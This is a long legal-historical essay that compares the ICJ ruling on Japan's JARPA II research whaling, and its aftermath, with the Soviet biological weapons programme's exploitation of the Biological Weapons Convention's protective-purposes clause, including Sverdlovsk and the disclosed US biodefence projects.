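Once the permits lost their exemption, Australia did not have to prove that the whaling was commercial. Two of the three rules it relied on mention "commercial" whaling, but the International Court of Justice read all three as covering any whaling that is neither scientific research under Article VIII nor aboriginal subsistence hunting. It reasoned that otherwise some undefined kinds of whaling would fall outside the convention.

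| Finding | Vote |
|---|---|
| The court has jurisdiction | Unanimous |
| The JARPA II permits fall outside Article VIII | 12 to 4 |
| Japan breached the moratorium on commercial whaling | 12 to 4 |
| Japan breached the factory-ship ban in taking fin whales | 12 to 4 |
| Japan breached the Southern Ocean Sanctuary in taking fin whales | 12 to 4 |
| Japan complied with the procedure for submitting permits | 13 to 3 |
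| Japan must revoke existing JARPA II permits and issue no more | 12 to 4 |

Japan breached the moratorium by issuing permits with catch limits above zero, so the breach covered humpback whales even though Japan had not killed any. Japan won on procedure because it had submitted its plan to the Scientific Committee, with the required information, before granting the first permit. A government can therefore follow the review procedure and still issue unlawful permits.

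Australia had also asked the court to order Japan to refrain from any future special-permit whaling that was not for research. The court saw no need for such an order, since every party to the convention already has that duty. It expected Japan to take account of the judgment's reasoning when considering any new permits. The judgment stopped JARPA II, but it did not bar Japan from designing another research programme that killed whales in the Antarctic.

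### The dissents

The court adopted its main findings by 12 votes to 4, with Judges Owada, Abraham, Bennouna and Yusuf voting against. Nationality explains little of this result, because only two of the 16 judges came from the countries in dispute. Owada was Japanese, and Charlesworth, who voted with the majority, was Australian. Australia had chosen her as a temporary judge because the court had no Australian member.

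In his dissent, according to the summary published by the International Court of Justice, Owada argued that the 1946 convention was meant to sustain both whale stocks and the whaling industry, and that it contains no idea of a permanent ban. He considered research under Article VIII part of this system of regulation, not merely an exception to it, because it produced the data the system depended on. When the commission adopted a moratorium that was open to later review, Japan set out to collect evidence for that review, and Owada found it difficult to see anything wrong in this.

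Owada then asked what "reasonable" could mean here. If reasonableness was a legal question, the convention had left the answer mainly to the government's good faith. If it was a scientific question, judges were not qualified to answer it. The majority said it was leaving science to scientists, but Owada thought it had made its own scientific assessment of sample sizes and methods.

Owada traced the phrase about "respectable scientific evidence" to a World Trade Organization dispute over hormones in beef. The appeal body in that case said a panel may check whether a government's risk assessment rests on coherent reasoning and respectable evidence, but may not carry out a fresh assessment. Owada thought that Japan had accepted this limited review and that the majority had used similar words while carrying out a fresh assessment.

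He also objected that the majority had reversed the burden of proof. He argued that international law presumes states act in good faith, so Australia should have had to show that the programme was unreasonable, with hard evidence if it was alleging that the research was a disguise for commercial whaling. Owada cited an earlier case about navigation on the San Juan river, in which the court had said that a challenger cannot just assert in general terms that a regulation is unreasonable. In his view, JARPA II might be far from perfect, but defects in a research programme do not make it commercial whaling. The chair of the Scientific Committee had said that the programme produced useful information about minke whales.

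*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Yusuf* objected to the test itself. Yusuf argued that the majority had brought in a standard of reasonableness from outside the treaty without explaining why the convention's own standards for judging a permit were inadequate. Those standards were in Article VIII, the rule on submitting permits for review and the commission's guidelines. He found few precedents for the reasonableness standard. In a 1989 case about an Italian factory, the court had discussed reasonableness because the treaty in that dispute prohibited arbitrary treatment. He also argued that evaluating the design of a whaling study was the Scientific Committee's job.

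Yusuf also found it paradoxical that the majority accepted JARPA II as broadly scientific research but denied that it was for the purposes of research. He wrote that if it was not designed for research, it could not "have simply stumbled into scientific research activities". Because the majority never found that the whaling was commercial, he saw no basis for holding that Japan had breached a moratorium on commercial whaling.

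Unlike Owada, Yusuf thought the convention's meaning had evolved. He wanted the court to ask whether the moratorium and the whale sanctuaries had shifted the treaty so far towards conservation that they now restricted the right to issue research permits. This approach could have led to a broader ruling against research whaling than the majority's. Despite this difference, both dissenters opposed the court's review of JARPA II's design.

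Abraham and Bennouna also wrote dissenting opinions and voted the same way as Owada and Yusuf on every point. Abraham agreed that the court had jurisdiction and was right to reject Japan's literal reading of the exclusion in Australia's declaration, but disagreed with the majority's reasoning on that issue.

### How closely a court should look

The majority has a good answer to Yusuf's paradox. If a study needed 100 whales and killed 850, it would still involve research, but the research would not explain most of the killing. This answer raises a problem with the remedy, however, because the court could in principle have objected only to the excess. It could hardly have calculated a lawful catch after declining to choose between scientific parameters, so it ruled on the programme as Japan had designed it.

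If left to the Scientific Committee, the matter would probably have stayed undecided, because the committee's role is advisory and its members are divided. Yusuf is right that the majority did not properly explain where its test came from, but the words "for purposes of" seem to require some comparison between what a state does and the purpose it claims.

Owada's argument about the burden of proof is harder to answer. The majority required Japan to explain its decision, then ruled against it because the evidence did not establish that the programme was reasonable. In a close case, that approach could condemn an honest programme that kept poor records. But Japan knew why its planners had chosen six years for one species and 12 for another, while Australia could only guess. If the court had required Australia to produce hard evidence of bad faith, a government could have protected itself by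 writing down as little as possible.

Part of the majority's case would also hold under the narrower review that Owada preferred. The plan's own calculations showed that the fin and humpback targets were too small for their purpose, and a judge can see that without deciding a scientific controversy. The minke target is less clear. Some specialists found the data useful, so a court that deferred to respectable scientific opinion might have upheld it.

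Legal commentary can overstate how far the majority went. Peel (2015), a legal scholar at the University of Melbourne, introduced the judgment as a finding that the programme "lacked scientific merit". The International Court of Justice said that it need not judge the merit of the programme's objectives, and it accepted that the work was broadly scientific. Peel's description therefore attributes to the court the kind of judgment that the majority said it was avoiding and that Owada accused it of making. The description is understandable, since published output and cooperation with other institutions look like measures of scientific quality.

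Because the majority's test takes a state's objectives as given, a government with broad aims can justify a larger catch than one with a narrow question. JARPA II's planners set out to model an ecosystem, which might have justified a very large sample if they had explained their calculations and revised them when the catch fell short. A better-documented programme with the same aims would be much harder to challenge, even if the government ran it mainly to keep its whaling fleet at sea.

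## Whaling after the judgment

Japan said it would comply with the judgment. It cancelled JARPA II, and in the 2014/15 season its ships went to the Antarctic without killing any whales. By then Japan had submitted a plan for a new programme that would kill whales, and it resumed the hunt in December 2015.

### A programme designed around the ruling

Under the new programme, NEWREP-A, Japan planned to kill 333 Antarctic minke whales a year and no fin or humpback whales. The programme would last 12 seasons, with a review after the first six. The annual minke target was 61 per cent below JARPA II's 850, but over 12 seasons it would have totalled about 4,000 whales.

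The Institute of Cetacean Research, the foundation that ran Japan's earlier programmes, also designed this one. According to its *NEWREP-A (New Scientific Whale Research Program in the Antarctic Ocean)*, the institute followed six guidelines it had drawn from the judgment: studies of non-lethal techniques, a more transparent calculation of sample sizes, a plan for seasons when the catch fell short, a fixed time span, more publications, and more cooperation with other institutions. Of the seven elements the court had named, only the scale of the killing has no separate item on the institute's list. A transparent calculation helps outsiders judge whether a catch is too large, but it does not make the catch reasonable.

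The institute openly says the programme was meant to prepare for commercial whaling of Antarctic minkes. It wanted to model the Antarctic ecosystem and to collect better biological data for the Revised Management Procedure, the whaling commission's method for calculating safe catch limits. Under the 2014 judgment, preparing for commercial whaling did not disqualify the research.

### The expert panel's review

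The commission's Scientific Committee sent the plan to a panel of experts, who met in Tokyo in February 2015. Japan's scientists could present their case but had to leave for the closed sessions. The Government of Japan's *Proponents’ preliminary response to the Report of the Expert Panel* quotes the panel's main conclusion that "the current proposal does not demonstrate the need for lethal sampling".

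The panel could not tell from the proposal whether lethal sampling was necessary. It considered Japan's objectives important and agreed that a catch of this size was very unlikely to harm the stocks. It also accepted that the usual way of determining a minke's age, from its ear plug, required a dead whale.

But the panel questioned how much these ages would improve the management of whaling. Japan had not estimated how much better the catch limits would be with more precise biological data, and the panel recommended computer simulations to find out. If the improvement was negligible, it would not matter that the data could come only from dead whales. The panel's question was better than the question of whether non-lethal methods could supply the same data, which had taken up much of the argument in court.

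The panel made 29 recommendations and wanted Japan to complete them before anyone reached a final conclusion on lethal methods and sample sizes. It thought a gap of two or three years in the data would do no serious harm. Japan replied that only 13 of the recommendations affected those two questions, and gave five of them priority, including the simulations. It objected that the panel seemed to want every conceivable non-lethal method ruled out first, including methods nobody had yet developed. In its view, a non-lethal method could replace killing only if it supplied the same data, in sufficient quantity and quality, at a reasonable cost. No existing method could do this for data on age, so Japan proposed to start killing whales while it continued to study the alternatives.

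Japan had a point about future methods, since a researcher cannot prove that nobody will ever invent a better technique. But the panel had given Japan a finite list of tasks and had said that a delay would do little harm. Japan did not explain why the research was too urgent to wait for simulations that might have shown it was unnecessary.

The full Scientific Committee did not agree on the matter later that year, and Japan kept its target. It killed exactly 333 whales in each of the four seasons from 2015/16 to 2018/19, or 1,332 in total. Matching the catch to the target removed one of the court's criticisms of JARPA II, but it did not show that the research needed 333 whales, which the panel had questioned. The programme ended before its six-year review, and the Institute of Cetacean Research confirms that the Scientific Committee never reviewed the results.

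### Resolutions and a closed courtroom

The commission had tried to delay any new permits. In September 2014 it adopted Resolution 2014-5 by 35 votes to 20, with five abstentions. The resolution instructed the Scientific Committee to review research programmes using criteria taken from the judgment. It also asked governments to issue no more permits until the commission itself had considered the committee's advice. Because the commission meets every two years, Japan would have had to wait until the October 2016 meeting. Japan voted against the resolution, which was not binding, and issued new permits before that meeting.

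In 2016 the commission set up a working group to examine special-permit programmes and report to its members. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Japan opposed the group's report at the next meeting, in 2018. At the same meeting, a majority adopted a declaration that lethal research was unnecessary. Governments could still issue permits under Article VIII.

Meanwhile, Japan had made another court case much harder to bring. On 6 October 2015, eight weeks before the fleet sailed, it replaced its declaration accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The new declaration excludes disputes over research on the living resources of the sea, and over their conservation, management or exploitation. Australia could therefore no longer rely on Japan's declaration to bring a whaling case, as it had in the case it won in 2014.

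Japan was entitled to make this exclusion, and many states attach exclusions to their declarations. Japan said the procedures of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which provide for scientific experts, were better suited to such disputes. No state used those procedures to challenge NEWREP-A, so whether the programme met the court's test remains unsettled. The programme therefore belongs with the contested uses of Article VIII rather than the proven breaches.

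### Following the meat instead of the research

Japan had more trouble with a different treaty in the North Pacific. In 2017 it began NEWREP-NP, a 12-year programme there that aimed to kill 134 sei whales and 170 minke whales a year. The fleet killed the sei whales on the high seas and brought the meat to Japan for sale.

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) restricts such landings even though nobody buys or sells anything across a border, because it treats bringing a specimen ashore from waters outside any state's jurisdiction as a form of trade, called "introduction from the sea". For the most strictly protected species, including the sei whale, the receiving country's government must certify that the specimen will not be used for primarily commercial purposes. Under guidance that CITES members have adopted, a use counts as primarily commercial unless its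 non-commercial aspects clearly predominate.

Japan argued that it was landing the whales for research, and it defended the meat sales on the same grounds as in the Antarctic. In October 2018 the CITES Standing Committee, which oversees compliance between full conferences, found that landing the meat and blubber was trade for primarily commercial purposes and that Japan had not complied with the convention. Japan promised to issue no more certificates for the time being.

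The International Court of Justice had reached a different result on similar sales because it was applying a different rule. Article VIII lets a government sell the meat to fund research, so the judges had to examine whether the research justified the number of whales killed. CITES required the committee to consider what would happen to the meat once it reached port, and a sei whale could supply useful tissue samples and still yield tonnes of meat for the market.

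It is much easier to find out whether someone has sold meat than whether a study needed 134 whales. Inspectors can check sales records without settling a dispute about statistics. A government also cannot pass a test on the product's use by writing a better research plan. Such a test reduces the financial incentive to kill more whales than the research needs.

However, a test on the product doesn't examine the research itself. A government could pass by giving the meat away, even if it killed far too many whales for a badly designed study. It could also fail by selling the meat to avoid waste, even if the study was well designed and needed every whale. The two tests therefore work better together, since the test on the research limits the killing and the test on the product limits the profit.

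Gaps in CITES also limited what the committee could do. Japan had entered a reservation when CITES members gave minke whales the strictest protection, so the rule did not restrict its landings of minke meat from the Antarctic. Its reservation for sei whales did not cover the North Pacific population, so the rule did apply to those whales, but only if they were caught outside national jurisdiction. It does not apply to sei whales that Japan catches in its own waters.

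### Japan leaves the convention

In September 2018 Japan made a final attempt to change the whaling commission, proposing a package that would have allowed some commercial whaling and made the commission's binding rules easier to change. Members rejected it by 41 votes to 27. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that Japan's vice-minister for fisheries then announced a "fundamental reassessment" of its position. On 26 December Japan gave notice of withdrawal from the convention, and its membership ended on 30 June 2019. Leaving was lawful, and other treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, also let members withdraw.

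Japan's explanation concerns the moratorium rather than the court. The Fisheries Agency of Japan's *捕鯨をめぐる情勢* (2025), an overview of whaling policy, notes that the commission was supposed to review the moratorium by 1990 but still has not. Lifting it would take three-quarters of the votes, and after more than 30 years of negotiation the agency sees no prospect of getting them. It also fears that other governments could extend the same protective reasoning to fish such as tuna.

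This complaint is serious, because the 1982 decision did promise a review. But the timing suggests that the CITES finding also mattered. The finding came a few weeks after the failed vote and threatened the sei whale hunt, the part of the research whaling that CITES could restrict. Under the policy Japan announced in December, it would hunt only in its territorial sea and exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. Whales caught there do not need a CITES certificate to be landed. Japan has not given CITES as its reason for leaving, so the connection is an inference.

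Japan also stopped killing whales in the Antarctic, though its research there continues. In the 2025/26 season, two ships surveyed whales for 34 days, took 87 small tissue samples from living animals and attached 24 satellite tags, according to the Institute of Cetacean Research's *Completion of Japanese Abundance and Stock-structure Surveys in the Antarctic (JASS-A) 2025/26* (2026). The crews saw 1,234 humpbacks but only 97 Antarctic minkes. The institute thinks recovering humpback and fin whales have displaced the minkes by competing with them for krill. JARPA II was partly meant to investigate a similar hypothesis by killing whales.

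The sightings cannot confirm that explanation, because counting whales does not show what they have eaten, and the institute believes that many minkes were in openings deep in the ice that its ships could not reach. Still, the institute now studies part of the same question without killing whales. Non-lethal methods of finding a whale's age have also advanced. The Government of Japan's *Japan’s Scientific Progress Report on Large Cetaceans in the fiscal year 2025* lists a published study that used DNA to estimate the ages of humpbacks near a Japanese island. The study makes the panel's advice to wait look more sensible, though it does not prove that the method would have been good enough for Antarctic minkes in 2015.

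### Commercial whaling in Japan's own waters

Japan resumed commercial whaling in July 2019, initially for minke, Bryde's and sei whales, and added fin whales in July 2024. *Initial allocations of TAC for 2026*, from the Fisheries Agency of Japan, gives the current quotas and last year's catches. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs compares the catch limits with estimates of whale numbers in the areas concerned. For three of the species, the quotas are slightly lower than the catch limits because the agency first subtracts the whales it expects to die in fishing nets.

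| Species | Catch in 2025 | Quota for 2026 | Catch limit as a share of estimated numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minke | 88 | 145 | 0.80% |
| Bryde's | 143 | 153 | 0.93% |
| Sei | 35 | 56 | 0.36% |
| Fin | 60 | 58 | 0.31% |
| Total | 326 | 412 | |

Japan's 2025 catch of 326 whales was about half its combined annual target of 637 under NEWREP-A and NEWREP-NP. Japan still collects scientific data from the whales it kills. Its progress report lists every catch as commercial, but also records that scientists examined each whale for at least 25 research items. Japan has thus returned to the older arrangement in which biologists get their samples from a commercial hunt.

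Japan calculates its limits with the commission's own method. The Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Japan’s continued cooperation with the IWC after its withdrawal from the ICRW* adds that international scientists, all members of the Scientific Committee, reviewed the calculations for fin, sei and Bryde's whales. These precautions are real but voluntary under the whaling convention, which no longer binds Japan. The law of the sea convention does require states to work through appropriate international organisations to conserve whales, though lawyers disagree about whether that means joining the commission. In 2024 Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Yoshimasa Hayashi, defended the addition of fin whales by calling whales "important food resources", ThePrint reported.

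The remaining members have objected to Japan's whaling but have been able to do little about it. In 2024 they passed a resolution on commercial whaling by 37 votes to 12. Japan had no vote because it was not a member. The European Union had proposed the resolution partly in response to Japan's expanded hunt, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*.

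The moratorium also survived the commission's most recent meeting, which ended in Hobart, Australia, on 2 October 2026. Antigua and Barbuda and four other countries had proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that offered a path back to commercial whaling. Grenada, which was not a sponsor, withdrew it on the last day, according to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026). A proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic fell four votes short of the required three-quarters majority. Campaigners quoted in taz's *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger* claim that Japan has formed an alliance of African and Caribbean states that now represents its interests in the commission. The members therefore remain divided over whaling, even though Japan has left.

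### Did the ruling end the abuse or move the whaling?

Japan has killed no whales in the Antarctic since early 2019. It was the last country using Article VIII to kill whales, and it now calls its hunt commercial. The judgment probably contributed to these changes by making a large research catch harder to defend, and it led Japan to set a lower target and a time limit.

The dates do not support giving the court most of the credit. The ruling stopped the Antarctic hunt for one season, and then Japan killed 333 minke whales a year for four years. That was well below JARPA II's target but more than three times the 103 Japan caught in 2012/13. Japan stopped killing whales under the research exemption only when it left the treaty and allowed commercial whaling. Norway's research catches also ended soon after it resumed commercial whaling.

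Japan's whaling moved outside the treaty, and the hunt is now smaller, stays out of the Antarctic and no longer depends on a claim of scientific purpose. But the commission lost its authority over one of the three countries that still hunt whales commercially. Japan now decides for itself which species to hunt and how many whales to kill, which is more discretion than it claimed under Article VIII.

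## The Soviet biological weapons programme and the protective-purposes clause

Japan published its whaling plans, so judges could compare the catch with the stated purpose, but the Soviet Union gave outsiders no such evidence about its biological weapons programme. In April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention and became one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep the official text and receive ratifications. Around the same time it began to enlarge the programme, putting much of the work inside a civilian organisation that supposedly made medicines.

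### What Article I bans and what it leaves out

Under Article I, members undertake "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" disease agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other ...".

Under this wording, whether a state is in violation depends partly on how much of an agent it has, but the article gives no figure for any agent. An accuser has to find out how much the state has and then argue about how much it needs for vaccine work, usually without access to the laboratory.

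Article I also does not mention research. Britain's draft of July 1969 would have banned "research aimed at production" of the forbidden agents, according to *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*. In an earlier paper, Britain proposed giving civil medical authorities access to any research that raised suspicion, and opening it to international investigation if required. The American and Soviet diplomats who drafted the final text left the word "research" out. The treaty does ban development, but governments have never agreed where research stops and development starts.

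The negotiators had practical reasons to accept this. Research bans are hard to police, because medical and military researchers investigate many of the same questions about a disease. The US Defense Intelligence Agency later called the two kinds of research "virtually indistinguishable" in *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986). A research ban might also have restricted the United States, because the defensive programme that President Nixon kept in 1969 could include research into the "offensive aspects" of disease agents where defence required it.

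Washington also thought it had little to lose. In 1969 the CIA believed the Soviet military doubted the usefulness of biological weapons. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, calls that assessment "far off the mark". Moscow had long resisted foreign inspections on its territory, so it would probably have accepted only a treaty without inspectors.

### How Biopreparat worked

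The Soviet army had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the programme was stagnating, and some generals saw no need for it now that they had nuclear weapons. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, largely credits its revival to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind the West after decades of official hostility, and Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He reportedly said that party leaders would never pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. The quotation may be apocryphal, but several former weapons scientists said he cared more about funding and influence than about weapons.

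The government decided on the expansion between 1969 and 1971. According to Zilinskas, a top-secret edict of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories. Smithson dates the organisation to a decree of 1973. Both could be right if the 1971 edict ordered its creation and the 1973 decree set it up.

Biopreparat answered to the 15th Directorate of the Ministry of Defence, which paid for it and supplied most of its staff, though it was officially a civilian body under a ministry for the medical and microbiological industries. This cover was unusually good because many of Biopreparat's plants really did also make veterinary and pharmaceutical products, some for export.

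The staff had cover stories of their own. Many scientists joined to do what looked like ordinary research on viruses or bacteria. Smithson describes what officials told them as they gained clearance:

- At the second level, scientists learned that the work had a military purpose, but only to defend the country against an aggressive American programme.
- At the third, they learned that the work was offensive and received an outline of some weapons projects.
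- At the fourth, they received details of particular weapons and some of the connections between them.

At the second level, officials were giving their own scientists the excuse that Article I provides. Some of the scientists probably believed it. At briefings, the KGB said that the United States was still developing biological weapons and had only pretended to stop. Zilinskas reports that some attendees found this a crude appeal to patriotism. Soviet officials had also had a chance to look for themselves in August 1972, when the health minister led a delegation to a former American weapons site that was becoming a cancer laboratory. He complained that the visit was superficial.

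According to Smithson, the programme employed about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 sites. Roughly 30,000 worked for Biopreparat, 15,000 for the 15th Directorate and 10,000 for the agriculture ministry, which studied crop and livestock diseases.

Some sites did not have to produce weapons in peacetime and instead kept production lines in reserve, including at Kurgan and Penza, two cities with large pharmaceutical plants. Staff periodically tested whether they could start production at short notice. The reserve lines gave the programme the capacity to make weapons later and also helped conceal it. If inspectors had found a line idle or making antibiotics, they would have had trouble proving a breach from the equipment alone.

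### What rests on documents and what rests on defectors

Zilinskas writes that the Soviet government's papers on the programme are still classified, and that the officers who ran it have spoken about it only to deny that it existed or that its purpose was offensive. Most of what outsiders know comes from Biopreparat's scientists, few of whom saw more than their own part of the work. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, was the best placed of them. He moved to the United States in 1992 and wrote a memoir.

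| Claim | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union had an offensive programme after joining the treaty | President Boris Yeltsin's admission in 1992, many former scientists, Western visits to the sites | Established, although Russia now denies it |
| Secret decrees of the early 1970s launched the expansion | Former scientists, and a later head of Ovchinnikov's institute, who described the decrees as "biosecurity" measures | Strong, but the dates differ |
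| About 65,000 people worked on it | Largely Alibek | Plausible but hard to check |
| Factories made tonnes of agent every year | Alibek | Disputed: the CIA and the US Defense Department thought he exaggerated |
| The plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could make 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten months | Former staff, and American visits after the Soviet collapse | Strong on the plant's great size, weaker on the exact figure |
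| The General Staff had plans for using the weapons | Alibek, and scientists repeating what military colleagues told them | Weak on the details |

The treaty treats production capacity and actual production differently. Outsiders have seen the capacity, but the evidence for yearly production comes mostly from one man. The case against the Soviet Union does not depend on his figures, because Russia's president admitted the violation.

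### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began to die of anthrax. The Soviet government blamed illegal sales of contaminated meat. American analysts suspected a nearby military compound, and in 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency published its reasons. Several early victims were military personnel, the army had taken control of the response within two weeks, and aircraft had reportedly sprayed rooftops with disinfectant. The spraying would make little sense if the source was bad meat.

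The agency was right about the source, but its numbers now look much too high. It estimated that up to 10 kilograms of spores had escaped, and it repeated reports of hundreds of deaths. Smithson puts the release at about 100 grams and the deaths in the dozens. The size of the release mattered legally because a defensive laboratory could at least try to justify holding 100 grams of anthrax, while 10 kilograms would point strongly to weapons.

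For more than a decade outsiders could not settle the question, and some Western scientists, including the American biologist Matthew Meselson, found the meat story plausible. After the Soviet collapse Meselson took a team to the city, interviewed victims' families and worked out where each victim had been in the days before the outbreak. The team reported in 1994 that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military compound, and that livestock had died farther out along the same line. The strip matched the direction of the wind on 2 April 1979, and meat sold around a city would not have produced that pattern. Local pathologists had also kept tissue samples, which showed that victims had inhaled the spores.

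Meselson and his colleagues proved where the anthrax came from, but not why the laboratory had it, since a vaccine institute could also release anthrax by accident. People who knew the programme provided the proof that the compound made weapons.

### A defector, some visits and an admission

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In January 1991 the Soviet government let American and British experts visit four Biopreparat sites. The visitors left convinced they had seen offensive work, though their hosts said it was all defensive. A Soviet group that included Alibek toured American sites that December, and he later said he had found no offensive programme there.

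While the programme was secret, Moscow could deny that it existed. Once foreigners had seen the laboratories, Moscow claimed that the work was protective. It could make this claim because Article I allows states to hold biological agents for protective purposes.

Yeltsin abandoned both positions in 1992, when he admitted that the Soviet Union had maintained an offensive programme in violation of the treaty and ordered it to stop. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in a joint statement to allow visits to one another's biological sites. Some visits to civilian sites took place in all three countries in 1993 and 1994, but the process broke down over access to military ones. Russian officials wanted equal access to Western facilities, including commercial plants, and objected that Russia was being treated as the only suspect. Zilinskas blames Russia, whose defence ministry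 had undermined Yeltsin's order and kept its own institutes closed to Western experts, who have never inspected them.

Russia withdrew the admission after Vladimir Putin succeeded Yeltsin at the end of 1999. It now officially maintains that the Soviet Union did only defensive research, which the convention permits.

The United States does not accept that Russia complies today. In its 2024 compliance report, the State Department assessed that Russia has an offensive programme. In the following year's edition, it warned that Russian research raises concerns about the treaty, according to The Washington Times (2025). These are one government's assessments, and the public versions contain little of the evidence behind them. Suspicion is reasonable because the institutes are closed, but their secrecy does not prove that they do offensive work.

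Russia makes similar accusations in return. In 2022 it became the first member to use the treaty's complaint procedure, claiming that American-backed laboratories in Ukraine were doing weapons work. The UN Security Council rejected its request for an investigation, with only Russia and China in favour. In April 2026 Dmitri Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, accused the United States and its allies of violating the convention through more than 300 laboratories worldwide. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026) points out that he offered no supporting documents. A month later Russia's envoy in Geneva accused Germany of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* adds that in 2026 Germany failed to submit its annual report on biological activities for the first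 time in 40 years. A missing report is weak evidence of a weapons programme, but members have few other official facts to cite.

### What the clause contributed

The timing suggests that the clause did not cause the programme. The Soviet army began its biological weapons work more than 40 years before the treaty, and the government probably decided on the expansion before diplomats had settled the text of Article I. Zilinskas attributes that decision to scientists' need for money, the generals' habit of copying American technology, and a belief that the Americans were cheating. None of these motives depended on an exemption. The work was also illegal under any reading of the clause, since bombs filled with disease agents have no peaceful use.

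A ban without exemptions would have left the Soviet weapons programme most of its cover. The Soviet Union had the world's largest industry for growing microbes as animal feed, which produced more than a million tonnes a year, and it also needed factories for antibiotics and vitamins. A treaty that outlawed every culture of anthrax would not have closed these plants, and they could have hidden weapons work just as well.

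The exemption did make violations harder to prove. The treaty allows protective research, so Soviet institutes could keep dangerous pathogens openly. Under a flat ban, a single confirmed culture would have been a breach. But the Soviet Union had serious problems with natural anthrax and plague, and would hardly have accepted a ban that stopped it making vaccines against them.

The clause set no numerical limit, which also helped the Soviet Union. In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency argued that the Soviet effort was "not consistent with any reasonable standard" of protective or peaceful need. The agency was right, but it could not point to a limit that the Soviet Union had exceeded, and Moscow could have disagreed about what was reasonable. In 1993 the Russian Foreign Intelligence Service published more specific indicators of a weapons programme, including vaccine stocks larger than peacetime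 needs and fermenters above a certain size. *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions* notes that the Soviet programme would always have matched the list, though a smaller programme might not.

A numerical limit would have made Soviet violations easier to prove, but only if inspectors could get in to measure. It would not have stopped the government from violating the treaty, since it was already lying about the rest of the programme.

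The convention's most damaging omission was that it did not require a state to explain its conduct. After Sverdlovsk the United States asked repeatedly what had happened, and the Soviet government kept blaming contaminated meat. Nobody had the authority to inspect the compound or take samples. Zilinskas lists the good chance of keeping the programme secret among six factors behind the decision to expand it. If he is right, the lack of inspectors encouraged the abuse more than the wording of the exemption did. Inspectors without inside information might still have missed a great deal. The 1991 visitors knew what to look for because a defector had told their governments.

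### The American projects disclosed in 2001

The same article later caused trouble for the United States. On 4 September 2001 *The New York Times* disclosed three secret projects that American officials described as defensive:

- In Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested copies of a Soviet bomblet, a small bomb for spreading disease agents. It used harmless substitutes for the agents.
- In Bacchus, a Defense Department agency set up a small production plant with commercially available equipment, to learn whether terrorists could do so without attracting attention. The plant made only harmless microbes.
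- In Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to make a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had modified, to find out whether the American vaccine worked against it.

Jefferson has the strongest legal case. Article I permits work for prophylactic purposes, which include testing a vaccine, and the test needs only a small amount of the strain that people may have to face. A critic can reply that making a more dangerous strain is also how a weapons programme starts, and that a rival who learned of the work would have only the US government's word for its purpose. This is a good argument for telling other members about such work, but it doesn't show that the work is illegal.

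Bacchus is also fairly easy to defend under the first part of the article, because harmless microbes have many peaceful uses. Its opponents worried more that another country could follow its example by building a small hidden plant and giving the same explanation.

Clear Vision is much harder to justify. The second part of Article I, which covers weapons and equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes", has no exception for protective work. Soviet engineers designed the bomblet for hostile use, and a copy has the same design. A doctoral thesis quoted in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions* includes munitions among the activities that a defensive programme "cannot easily" justify.

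American officials replied that the copies were meant to measure the threat, that they lacked parts a working bomb would need, and that nobody intended to use them. This fits the long-standing American view that the ban on equipment depends partly on its makers' intentions. The government's own lawyers disagreed about it at the time. The treaty's text seems to favour the objection, since the missing exemption would make little difference if good intentions were enough to make a weapon lawful.

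No court or treaty body has ruled on any of the three projects, so they remain contested rather than proven violations. They also fit awkwardly among the stretched exemptions, which states pursue openly, because the United States kept them secret until journalists found out and left them out of its annual reports to other members. After the disclosure, it acknowledged the work and defended it as permitted by the treaty. It had no stockpile or large factories, and nothing on record suggests a programme comparable to the Soviet one.

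The projects did weaken the United States' standing to accuse other countries. It considers it lawful to make small amounts of agent, test them and even build a single munition, as long as the aim is defence. *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions* asks on what basis it can then call another country's programme offensive. In 2002 a senior American official said, without giving evidence, that Cuba had a limited offensive research effort, and newspapers reported that Cuba had been experimenting with anthrax. The United States had itself been experimenting with anthrax since 1969. Fidel Castro replied that Cuba's institutes were open to visitors, but no international team went. A private American group toured nine sites that October, including only five of the 11 that Cuba had listed in its reports to other treaty members.

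### Talks on verification

From 1995 to 2001, members negotiated an addition to the treaty that would have required declarations and allowed visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, six weeks before the newspaper disclosed the three projects. The US government argued that the measures would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of its biodefence laboratories and drug companies. Both concerns were reasonable, but rejecting the draft left every member free to decide for itself what its protective work required.

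Many governments still believe that nobody can monitor this treaty. Smithson disagrees, because UN inspectors exposed Iraq's programme despite great efforts to conceal it. But those inspectors had powers that the Security Council imposed on a defeated country, and few governments would accept such powers voluntarily.

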